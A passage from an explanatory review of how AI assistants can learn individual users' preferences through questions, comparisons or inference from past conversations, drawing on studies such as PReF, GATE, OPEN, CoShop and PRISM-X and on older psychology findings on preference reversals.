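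The learned connections between preferences mattered much more. When the researchers removed them, the results stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions were asked. Each answer then improved the prediction only for the criterion it addressed, and users were indifferent to most criteria.

In the PReF simulations, by contrast, 15 chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones. One likely reason for the difference is that CAPE's random questions were more useful. They came from a list of only 15 relevant criteria, so five questions covered a third of the list. In PReF, two responses picked at random may hardly differ in anything the user cares about.

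The form of the answers probably matters too. A rating directly shows the user's opinion of one criterion, whereas a choice between two responses depends on everything that differs between them. PReF therefore benefits from finding pairs that clarify what earlier choices left unclear. Each further comparison helps less, so it can take many random comparisons to match a small lead in accuracy.

CAPE's selection rules look only one question ahead. Bose and colleagues have not tested whether planning several questions together would do better, but they expect planning to matter more when the system is allowed fewer questions or has a poorer model of how preferences go together.

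### How asking can make a response worse

A language model that lacks CAPE's statistics has to decide what to ask and how to use the answers. Li and colleagues tested this with 21 models on ten sets of tasks, ranging from mathematics to social reasoning. Each model answered once without information about the user and once after a chance to ask up to five questions. In 61 (29%) of the 210 combinations of model and task set, average fit was lower after the model tried to personalise its responses. Each combination averages over 1,000 pairs of users and problems, so the 29% is not the share of individual conversations that went wrong.

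On the scale from generic response to full knowledge, the results ranged from −50% (OpenAI's o3 on logic problems) to 40% (Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics). Even the best result was far below what the population average achieved in Bose and colleagues' test, though the two studies used different selections of criteria.

The floral designer's conversation shows how asking questions can make an answer worse. She wanted visual explanations, analogies from gardening and plenty of detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku first asked whether she would like to go through the problem step by step, and she said yes. Its generic answer already did this, so the question revealed nothing useful. It then asked her to confirm two percentages that were stated in the problem. The final answer was again step by step, but it was shorter, no longer checked the result, and still had no pictures or gardening analogies.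 The judge's grade for depth of explanation fell from 5 to 3, and the overall fit fell from 2.82 to 2.56.

The model could have avoided most of this loss by keeping everything in the generic answer that the user hadn't objected to. Instead, it focused the response on the one preference it had found. An answer to a question is evidence about one preference, and a system that treats it as a full description of the user may discard good features of its generic answer.

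Asking more questions did not reliably make responses fit users better. Models that asked more tended to produce better-fitting responses (a correlation of 0.445). But when Li and colleagues set the number of questions models had to ask, a higher number improved the fit on social reasoning and worsened it on mathematics and science.

Personalisation also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of problems when they knew nothing about the user, 61.8% when they received the full preference profile, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the loss therefore came from following preferences while solving the problem. Accuracy fell most in competition mathematics, by 12.1%, but rose by 5.4% on common-sense questions.

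These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use information about a user. Each model responded to 1,000 requests based on real conversations with a Chinese assistant, once with a short profile of the user and once without. A reward model trained on real users' choices and shown the profile preferred the personalised response only 45.2% of the time. In a separate test, this reward model predicted real users' choices about as accurately as human annotators did (82% against 83%).

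The profiles gave facts such as age, education and region, so the models had to guess what these implied about preferences. Such guesses were more useful at a cold start, when there was no earlier conversation to draw on. The reward model preferred the personalised response 50.2% of the time at a cold start, compared with 41.2% when there was an earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 was the only model that benefited from the profiles with every group of users. It was also the only one that didn't systematically shorten its responses when it had a profile, and the models that shortened theirs most did worst.

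In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern with real people. Participants talked to four models, one of which had a description of them in its prompt. The description covered either their demographics alone or their demographics and a summary of their past preferences. Participants rated this model 3.6 points out of 100 lower than the generic model, largely because its answers were shorter.

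Models do better when users say plainly what they want. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), most models personalised well when simulated users volunteered their preferences. It is therefore probably safer to ask about the response itself, such as whether to include analogies, than about the user's background, because the model has less to infer from the answer.

### Tests with real people

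The most direct test of whether asking people improves on a general guess used choices between lotteries. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people make 13 such choices and then 13 similar ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the second set. It was right 65% of the time with no information about the person and 74% of the time when given all 13 earlier choices. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices reached 75%, so there was probably little more that Claude could have learned from them.

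The choice of questions made a clear difference. Two easy questions, in which one lottery was plainly better and nearly everyone chose it, raised accuracy from 65% to only 68%. Two hard ones raised it to about 71%, which was two thirds of the gain from asking all 13. But the 65% baseline came from a language model's guess about people in general. An average of real people's choices might have been more accurate, in which case the questions might have added less.

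*PRISM-X* compared general and individual knowledge in ordinary conversations. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on the pooled ratings from the original PRISM study and another that also learned a separate representation of each participant. The 530 participants talked to the models without knowing which was which. They rated the pooled model 4.33 points out of 100 higher than a generic model, and the individual model 5.78 points higher than the generic model. Three quarters of the individual model's improvement therefore came from what participants had in common.

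The individual model's further advantage of about 1.5 points was statistically significant but small. Asking could probably achieve more, because the model learned from participants' ratings in ordinary conversations two years earlier, not from questions chosen to reveal their preferences. Much of the pooled model's advantage over the generic model came from having learned to write longer answers, which people tended to rate more highly.

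Asking questions can also change how people judge the response, which makes the value of asking harder to measure. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendations followed their answers. For the others, the researchers chose between the same options at random. People who had answered questions accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 61%.

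However, they accepted more recommendations that broke a stated requirement, such as a two-week wait for a lock they needed within one week (52% against 39%). They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, while the others spent 81. Some of the higher acceptance may therefore reflect less careful checking rather than a better fit. To separate these two explanations, researchers could ask everyone the same questions and give half of them recommendations based on the population average instead of their own answers.

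## Is it better to ask for comparisons, ask in words, or infer from past conversations?

The form of a question affects how hard it is to answer and how much the answer reveals. A choice between two responses gives at most one bit of information, and less if people make mistakes. An answer in words can give as much information as many comparisons.

Asking in words can also reveal preferences that a system's designers did not anticipate. A user can write that they want a source for every claim, whereas a comparison reveals this only if one response has sources and the other doesn't. However, the user has to know that sources matter to them and think to say so. Choosing between two responses doesn't require that insight, but reading two 150-word answers takes over a minute at an ordinary speed.

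Passive inference requires nothing extra from the user, but the system has to work out what they want from conversations they had for other reasons.

### Letting a language model write the questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li and colleagues compared several ways of asking real people about their preferences. Their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), gives GPT-4 the user's answers so far and instructs it to write the question that would reveal the most. They tested open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for the user to judge. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences without being asked any questions. In the news task, two more groups labelled real articles as interesting or not.

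Each participant spent up to five minutes on one method in one of three tasks. They then answered a set of test questions, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers from what they had written earlier:

- For news recommendation, they said which of 16 articles they would like to read.
- For moral judgement, they said in which of 28 situations it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.
- For email validation, they said which of 54 strings looked like proper email addresses.

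Each group had between 19 and 31 people. They disagreed enough for asking to be useful, because the average test question was about as uncertain as one that splits people 77% to 23%.

GPT-4 gave its predictions as probabilities. If it gave "yes" 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured how far each method raised this score above GPT-4's score without any information, with more credit for raising it early. Open-ended questions did better than written descriptions in the news and email tasks and about as well in the moral task. In the news task, they also did better than labelling real articles.

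The differences were less clear after the full five minutes, so a large part of the benefit of asking questions was speed. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues compared a GATE method with written descriptions in ten settings. GATE did better in six by final score and in seven when the measure included speed.

Participants also generally rated answering questions as less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. Those who wrote about their taste in news overestimated how much they had covered, rating their coverage 5.3 out of 7 at first but only 3.9 after seeing the test articles. In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information, though this could be due to chance. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but then accepted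 one that ended in ".edu".

Answers in words can also be ambiguous. One participant answered no to a question generated by GPT-4 about whether an email address should contain a full stop after the @ sign, but later accepted an address that had one. The participant may have meant only that the full stop was optional. GPT-4 predicted the later choice correctly. When the researchers repeated the predictions with GPT-4o, it interpreted the earlier answer literally and got the choice wrong. With GPT-4o, open-ended questions were still the best method for news, but no longer for email.

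GATE relies on the language model to identify what information about the user is still missing, and this can fail. Mixtral, an open model the researchers also tried, learned that a user liked post-apocalyptic fiction and asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for emergencies.

### Choosing comparisons and putting them into words

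*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model to choose which questions to ask. Its system, OPEN, first has GPT-4 list ten features that might matter to a news reader, such as whether an article discusses science. OPEN then keeps many candidate sets of weights for these features, each set describing a possible user. It predicts choices with the Bradley-Terry model.

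Each question offers two options, each with two features. The 45 possible options form 990 pairs, and OPEN picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option. After the user chooses, OPEN gives more influence to the candidate weights that made this choice likely and generates new candidates similar to them.

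In the experiment, people answered questions for five minutes and then picked one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. Each condition had 39 to 48 participants. The best results came when OPEN both chose the comparisons and made the predictions. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than comparisons, whether OPEN or GPT-4 had chosen the comparisons.

The experiment therefore doesn't show which kind of question reveals more. GPT-4 made poor use of people's choices, and OPEN's statistical model can't process free text, so the experiment didn't test open-ended questions with statistical predictions. A developer who plans to put the answers straight into an assistant's prompt should probably ask in words. Comparisons are more useful when a separate model tracks the weights.

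Two features of the test may also have favoured OPEN. The test questions were comparisons, like the questions OPEN asks, and the score measured improvement since before the first answer. OPEN's initial weights are centred on zero, so its first predictions are guesses, whereas GPT-4's may already be better than chance and so have less room to improve.

Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted people's choices poorly compared with the weights OPEN had learned. One reason is that a ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than the next. Suppose two readers both rank science first, followed by travel and food. The first reader's weights are 3, 2 and 2, and the second's are 5, 2 and 2. Given a choice between an article about science and one about travel and food, the first reader would prefer travel and food (4 against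 3) and the second would prefer science (5 against 4). A single comparison can tell them apart, although they would describe themselves in the same way. This may also help explain why PReF's simulated users preferred responses based on comparisons to responses based on written instructions.

However, participants found comparisons about as mentally demanding as the other methods, including open-ended questions. The wording of the questions mattered more than their format. When people had to interpret OPEN's lists of features without GPT-4's help, the predictions became significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". Others complained that GPT-4's open-ended questions were repetitive or ignored what they had said.

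### Inferring preferences from conversations

Five minutes of questions is a lot to ask of a user who only wants a recipe. Using past conversations takes no extra effort from the user, and a regular user may have hundreds of them. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) train a language model to turn these conversations into a short written summary of each user. A reward model uses the summary to predict which responses the user will prefer. The two models are trained together, so the language model learns to write summaries that improve the predictions. When GPT-4o was given the summary, its responses beat its default ones 72% of the time. Users can also read and correct a summary, which is hardly possible with a list of learned weights.

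Inference becomes harder when people only hint at what they want. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on long conversation histories in which 100 fictional users revealed their preferences. The users did this in four ways, from a direct statement to scattered remarks about good and bad experiences. The responses fitted the user less well when preferences were expressed less directly and when the histories were longer. For the GPT-5 models, adding one sentence telling them to consider the user's past preferences improved the results about as much as more elaborate methods did. So part of the problem was that the models didn't use what they could have inferred.

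Tests with fictional users may make inferring preferences look easier than it is. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested inference on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Human annotators judged the results of three steps: inferring lasting facts and preferences from past conversations, deciding which matter for a new request, and using them in the response.

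In the first step, Llama 3.3 70B inferred attributes such as "user prefers bullet-points" for 47 real users and 30 users from synthetic datasets. The share of attributes that annotators rejected or were unsure about was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the doubtful cases:

- In 53.9%, the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French.
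- In 20.3%, the conversation contained no visible evidence for the attribute.
- In 16.1%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. One user who asked for a fictional cover letter became someone with five years of marketing experience.

Many of these errors are avoidable. The researchers trained a small model on the annotators' judgements to flag doubtful attributes, which Llama then revised or removed. In a test with 250 attributes, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Some of this gain may come from vaguer statements, which are easier to accept but also less useful.

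The second step was to decide which attributes should affect the response to a new request. The annotators considered about 20% of them relevant, while the models selected 40–60%. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, so agreement between several models is weak evidence that an attribute matters. The table shows how the selections of some of the models compare with the annotators' majority view:

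| Model | Selected attributes that annotators also considered relevant | Relevant attributes that the model selected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on annotators' judgements | 61% | 67% |

This training made the small Qwen model much more selective about which user attributes it used. For example, it stopped treating a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. But it also began to miss about a third of the relevant attributes.

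For the third step, five models received only attributes that the annotators had judged relevant. Even so, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised responses as equal to or worse than a generic one. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, responses by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged slightly above 3, and those by Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 averaged below it.

Language models that judged the same responses gave higher ratings than the annotators did. Several open models favoured responses that explicitly mentioned an attribute, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", while the annotators were indifferent to such phrases. Many results with simulated users depend on model judges, so they may overstate how much real people would benefit.

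The study also has a weakness, which is that its annotators had not written the conversations. They had to guess what the users would like, and they agreed with one another only modestly. Zhang and colleagues also identified users by their internet address, so some "users" may have been several people who shared a connection. But participants in *PRISM-X*, who judged responses to their own messages, also rated a model that had a description of them below the generic one.

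Asking would help with only some of these problems. If an assistant asks the user how technical a response should be, it doesn't have to infer this from old conversations or decide whether an old preference applies. It still has to use the reply to write a better response, and the third step shows that models often fail at this even with relevant information.

### What ChatGPT offers its users

ChatGPT lets users state their preferences and also infers them. The simplest way to state a preference is to pick a personality from a menu, which offers the default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. According to OpenAI, the choice changes the tone of the conversation but not what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. If a user who has chosen Friendly asks for code, the code stays plain.

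Users can also set four characteristics (warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists) to more, default or less, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Together with the seven personalities, this gives 567 combinations, so a user's choices could provide up to 9.1 bits of information about their preferences. That is as much as 33 comparisons would provide if people picked their favourite 80% of the time. The real figure must be much lower, because some combinations are far more popular than others and many people never open the settings. Still, menus are easier than self-description in one way, because users only have to recognise an option they like.

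Users can write custom instructions for anything the menus don't cover, telling ChatGPT about themselves and how it should respond. Changes to these instructions apply only to future conversations.

ChatGPT's memory has moved from stated preferences towards inference. When OpenAI introduced it in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a user asking ChatGPT to remember an upcoming trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn information from past conversations without users asking it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a more capable version from June 2026, which also updates memories as time passes. In OpenAI's own tests, the score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

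Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, although the summary may leave things out. They may also see which sources contributed to a response and mark each as relevant or not. These controls address the false and irrelevant attributes that Zhang and colleagues found in the first two steps. But users have to look for the mistakes themselves, and someone who never opens the summary won't discover that ChatGPT has wrongly recorded that they are learning French.

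ChatGPT sometimes asks users to compare two responses, but to improve ChatGPT generally rather than to personalise it for them. *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the accompanying text as "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The writer complains that the two responses were nearly identical, apart from a capital letter, and that on other occasions both were wrong. Google also shows pairs of responses in AI Studio, its site for developers, to learn which outputs users find most helpful. Lambert notes that companies may use such choices to train future models or only to evaluate them.

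Neither company describes using these choices to adapt responses to the person who made them. The choices could in principle be used for that too, but only if the two responses differed clearly in something the user might care about.

### When each method is useful

Written statements work best for preferences that people can easily name and that rarely change, such as a vegetarian diet or a dislike of emojis. The user states these once and the assistant can apply them for years. Open-ended questions are a good way to find out what else matters to the user, because the answers aren't limited to a preset list of features.

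Comparisons are more useful for trade-offs, such as how much extra length a user will accept for more detail. Most people would say they want answers that are both short and thorough, and two sample answers show them what they would have to give up. To save reading time, the samples can be opening paragraphs instead of complete answers.

These two methods can work together. If a user cares about something that a system like PReF doesn't measure, an open-ended question could reveal it, and a few comparisons could then measure how much it matters to them. As a step in this direction, Handa and colleagues suggest developing open-ended questions whose answers OPEN's statistical model can use.

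Inference is most useful for regular users who make similar requests, and it can't help with users who have no past conversations. Its results are often doubtful, so an assistant should treat them as guesses to check. If an inferred attribute has a 58% chance of being right, as in the test before revision, asking the user to confirm it yields 0.98 bits of information. At 95%, asking yields only 0.29 bits, so the assistant could usually act without asking.

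Suppose an assistant remembers that a user asking about back pain is a physical therapist. It might infer that they want a technical answer, but they could be preparing a leaflet for patients. One short question about who the answer is for would settle this, and the therapist wouldn't have to describe their preferences from the beginning.

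## What if users do not yet know what they prefer?

A physical therapist who asks an assistant about back pain can immediately say who the answer is for. But if the assistant asks patients whether their exercises should follow the McKenzie method, most won't know. Some will pick an answer anyway, and the system will store it as a preference.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that assistants too often treat users as experts who can state every preference when asked. Their example is a first-time buyer of hiking boots. Tread depth affects which terrain the boots are safe on, but a buyer who has never thought about tread can't answer a question about it. They may also not recognise the right boots in a list of recommendations.

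### What people need before they can answer

The argument builds on a distinction economists draw between search, experience and credence qualities. Buyers can judge search qualities, such as a product's price, by looking. They can judge experience qualities, such as how comfortable a shoe is after a day's walking, only by using the product. They can hardly judge credence qualities, such as whether a fabric is free of toxins, without expert knowledge.

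Saracay and colleagues use the distinction to describe what an assistant must do before a user can state a preference. The assistant only needs to ask about a search quality, but it has to show examples of an experience quality and explain a credence quality. The category also depends on the user, since a tailor needs no explanation of how viscose differs from lyocell.

The researchers tested this on 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. They asked each person about ten features, such as the neckline and the material, and the person could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. People then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and 75% after asking for an explanation. However, the study counted any written preference, so it doesn't show that people would have kept the same preferences after wearing the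 sweater.

### The CoShop test

Saracay and colleagues also built CoShop, a benchmark for shopping assistants. It has 300 simulated shoppers, each based on a real person's history with clothes, films or books. Each shopper has one target item, which the real person bought or rated highly. The shopper starts with opinions on only a few features (about four of the 37 relevant ones for clothes) and forms others only when the assistant asks, shows or explains as the feature requires. After at most five turns of conversation, the assistant searches a catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the target. The success rates were:

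| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

These results arose because the shoppers learned too little from talking to the models, not because the models searched poorly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a complete list of the shopper's preferences at the start, it succeeded 94.3% of the time on average, compared with 27.6% after a conversation. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. None of the models volunteered explanations of technical features, although their instructions summarised the theory.

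More informative examples helped GPT-4.1 mini, whose average success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of items with complete ones. The two models given access to the shopper's history did worse with all three kinds of product than they did without it, though some of the differences were small.

CoShop's scores may exaggerate how hard it is to help real shoppers. CoShop used purchase statistics to decide which features need an explanation, so all 100 simulated readers needed one before they could have a view on a book's author. The target item also fixes the simulated shopper's preferences in advance, so an example can help the shopper discover a preference but can't influence it. CoShop therefore tests whether assistants help uninformed people, but leaves out the possibility that the way of asking affects what people prefer.

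### How the question can change the answer

Psychologists have had evidence of this for more than fifty years. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

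Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the students (73%) set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Across all students, this happened in 83% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal happened in only 6% of the cases where they had chosen the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that random mistakes alone could not produce this pattern. The students were not indifferent either, because they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

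The researchers attribute this to people approaching the two tasks differently. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the risk, usually by too little. A choice has no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more. One student in a later experiment said his view of the riskier bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

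The effect persisted when Lichtenstein and Slovic took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played with their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). When players had chosen the safer of two favourable bets, they still priced the riskier one higher 81% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safer bet all three times. But he had priced it at 400 points each time, and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. His answers were fairly steady within each format, so repeating either question would not have revealed that the two formats gave opposite rankings. At his final prices, someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one he liked better, buy that back for 400, and repeat the cycle for a profit of 150 points each time.

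Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them, and asks in what sense preferences exist if different methods give different rankings. An assistant that collects ratings might therefore build a different profile of the same person than one that collects comparisons. Comparisons may also draw attention to differences that don't matter in ordinary use, where people read one response at a time. For example, a long answer may look thorough beside a short one but seem tedious on its own.

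### Position, wording and order

Even the position of an option can affect whether people choose it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one and gave reasons that had nothing to do with position. A reward model that attributed these choices to the stockings themselves would give the rightmost pair a reward about log 4, or 1.4, higher than the leftmost.

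Designers can correct for the effect of position fairly easily. Suppose being on the right adds $b$ to a response's apparent reward. When $y_1$ is on the right, the user's choices reflect a difference of $r(y_1) - r(y_2) + b$, and when it is on the left, they reflect $r(y_1) - r(y_2) - b$. The average of the two is the true difference. A system can also estimate $b$ from many users' choices, so no user has to answer every question twice.

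Wording is harder to correct for, because there may be no neutral version. Ghafouri and colleagues had people rate the harmfulness of paired requests that meant the same thing but used different words. In 16.7% of cases, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. The result comes from only three pairs of requests, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

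The wording of the question can also affect which option people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes in a simple driving game. One route might have earned more points so far, while the other showed better decisions, so either could reasonably count as better. In some settings, changing only the question shifted people's choices towards one of these meanings. Designers can therefore make a question more precise. For personalisation, "Which answer would you rather have received?" is probably a better question than "Which answer is better?"

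In active elicitation, an accidental first answer affects the system's estimate of the user's preferences and also determines what it asks next. If a patient rejects a technical answer only because that sample was badly written, the system may stop asking about technical detail.

Users may not notice when a system has misunderstood them. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one before asking for the justification, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One person chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised details that appeared only in the one they had rejected.

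This doesn't prove that the participants had no preferences, because they were judging other people's conversations, the page showed only one response, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. But it is a reason for caution about letting users correct a stored profile. Someone whose profile wrongly says they prefer formal answers may accept this and even think of a reason for it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which such false feedback changed people's later choices between faces and how they intended to vote.

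### Later tasks and later dates

A preference someone forms while answering one question may not apply to the next task. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that comparisons between responses usually record how well a response serves a particular purpose, such as following instructions. People also make different trade-offs in different situations. Someone may accept a long answer to a mathematics problem to be sure it is correct, but not a long answer about what to cook.

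Preferences also change over time. A patient who has read about back pain for months may now want the technical terms that were once confusing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people sometimes change their tastes on purpose, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better, and sometimes adapt them to whatever is available. A stored profile becomes outdated unless someone updates it. It can also prolong an old preference, because a patient who only receives plain answers has little chance to discover that technical ones would now be better.

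Some parts of a user's profile probably go out of date faster than others. Most participants in PRISM-X stood by their general wishes after two years. A dislike of emojis may last just as long, but a user may stop needing beginners' explanations within weeks.

### Preferences and values

Even stable preferences may be poor evidence of what a person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks options without giving the reason. A patient might choose the shorter answer about back pain because long texts are tiring, or because the longer one mentions a frightening symptom. A patient who finds long texts tiring will probably want short answers about tax as well, but a choice made out of fear of a symptom is no evidence of what the patient wants from answers about tax.

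On this account, people judge the options by several values, such as honesty and kindness, weigh these values against one another in the situation, and then choose. A comparison records only the final choice. Sometimes people can't weigh the values against one another. Suppose a candid answer about a serious illness scores 5 for honesty and 2 for comfort, and a gentler one scores 2 for honesty and 5 for comfort. A patient may consider neither better. If the two were equal, raising the candid answer's comfort score to 3 would make it the better one, but the patient may remain just as torn. A single reward score for each answer can't represent this, because it must either rank one answer higher or make them equal.

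People can also prefer things they have little reason to want. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) note that choices reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure as well as values. Putting a career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from pressure. Some theorists would therefore rely on the preferences people would have if they were well informed and free of such influences. Edelman and colleagues respond that someone must then decide which information and influences matter, and preferences alone can't settle that. They argue that even choosing what to ask people requires a view about values. To find out whether someone values integrity, a designer has to know that a choice between truthfulness and kindness is relevant.

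AI researchers often skip this step. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

The objection is weak for much of what assistants personalise, since a person who likes bullet points doesn't need a deeper reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learned rewards for limited tasks where people readily trade one value for another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. For general assistants, they propose that developers aim for the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but it treats them as uncertain and considers the values behind them. This matters most in conversations about subjects like illness or grief, where a passing preference can conflict with something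 the user cares about more.

One remedy is to ask users for their reasons. Their answers may be unreliable, since people in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they had not made. But a reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. If a user wants sources so they can check claims, and still endorses that reason after thinking it over, the assistant can apply it to requests that the user's comparisons didn't cover.

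### How far asking again can help

Supporters of elicitation can reply that unstable preferences call for better questions. A system could repeat some questions, ask separately about different kinds of task and let new answers gradually replace old ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend similar checks for annotators, such as repeating items and varying the wording and order, and would give less weight to answers that change.

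This works well against careless mistakes and gradual change. Suppose an answer has an error variance of $v$ when the user gives it, and the preference then drifts at random, adding a variance of $s^2$ each month. After $t$ months, the answer deserves the following weight relative to a new one:

$$\frac{v}{v + s^2 t}$$

If six months of drift add as much uncertainty as the original error, a six-month-old answer counts half as much as a new one, and an 18-month-old answer a quarter as much. The system would then ask about a topic again once the old answers counted for little.

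Repetition is much less useful when the question's format produces the answer. More choices between the two bets would only have raised a system's confidence that the student preferred the safer one, and more prices would have raised its confidence in the opposite. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that consistency checks can't detect a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something else. Asking separately about each kind of task also takes many comparisons. Ten for each of five kinds would make 50, before any repeats.

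An assistant doesn't need to resolve all this to adapt its style. There may be no fact about which bet the student really preferred, but the assistant only needs to know whether its next response will suit the user. It can treat its profile as a guess, show the user a response and adjust if the user objects, since a user will immediately notice a problem such as too much jargon.

Letting users revise their preferences doesn't help when they can't tell that a response is wrong for them. A patient who doesn't know that numbness in a leg can be a sign of something serious may keep choosing a shorter answer that omits this warning. The assistant would have to explain the risk before asking which answer the patient prefers, but its choice of what to explain can also influence what the patient comes to want.

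## Which behaviour should follow the user, and which should be the same for everyone?

If a patient keeps choosing short answers about back pain, those choices show what the patient likes, but not whether the assistant should be free to leave out the warning about a numb leg. In practice, the developer decides this for every user.

Personalisation therefore leaves fewer things to decide collectively. Arrow's theorem is no obstacle when each user gets a separate response, but users still share the limits on what they can ask for. They also share the default, which is how the assistant behaves towards people who haven't stated a preference. The default matters a lot because an assistant can ask only a few questions and many people never open the settings.

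A user can replace a default by asking for something else, whereas a limit holds whatever the user wants. If $r(x, y, u)$ is user $u$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, an assistant that respects limits gives the response

$$y^*(x,u) = \underset{y \in S(x)}{\arg\max}\; r(x,y,u)$$

In bounded personalisation, the assistant gives each user the response with the highest reward for that user among $S(x)$, the set of responses that the developer permits. The user's preferences determine which permitted response they get, but do not affect what the set contains.

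The developer has to guess a new user's reward. The most popular response isn't always the best one. In the Pell Grant example, most students preferred not to read about the grant, but leaving it out hurt the others far more than including it would have bothered the majority. It also matters which mistakes users can correct. Users can tell the assistant to drop a warning they don't want, but they don't know to ask for one they never saw.

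### Three meanings of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things this can mean:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
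- A steerably pluralistic model can take on a particular perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of thought, and answer consistently with it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose 60% of a country's people want to legalise cannabis and a user asks whether that is a good idea. An Overton pluralistic model would set out both positions. A steerable model would argue for whichever position the user wanted to hear about. A distributional model would favour legalisation in 60% of conversations and oppose it in the rest.

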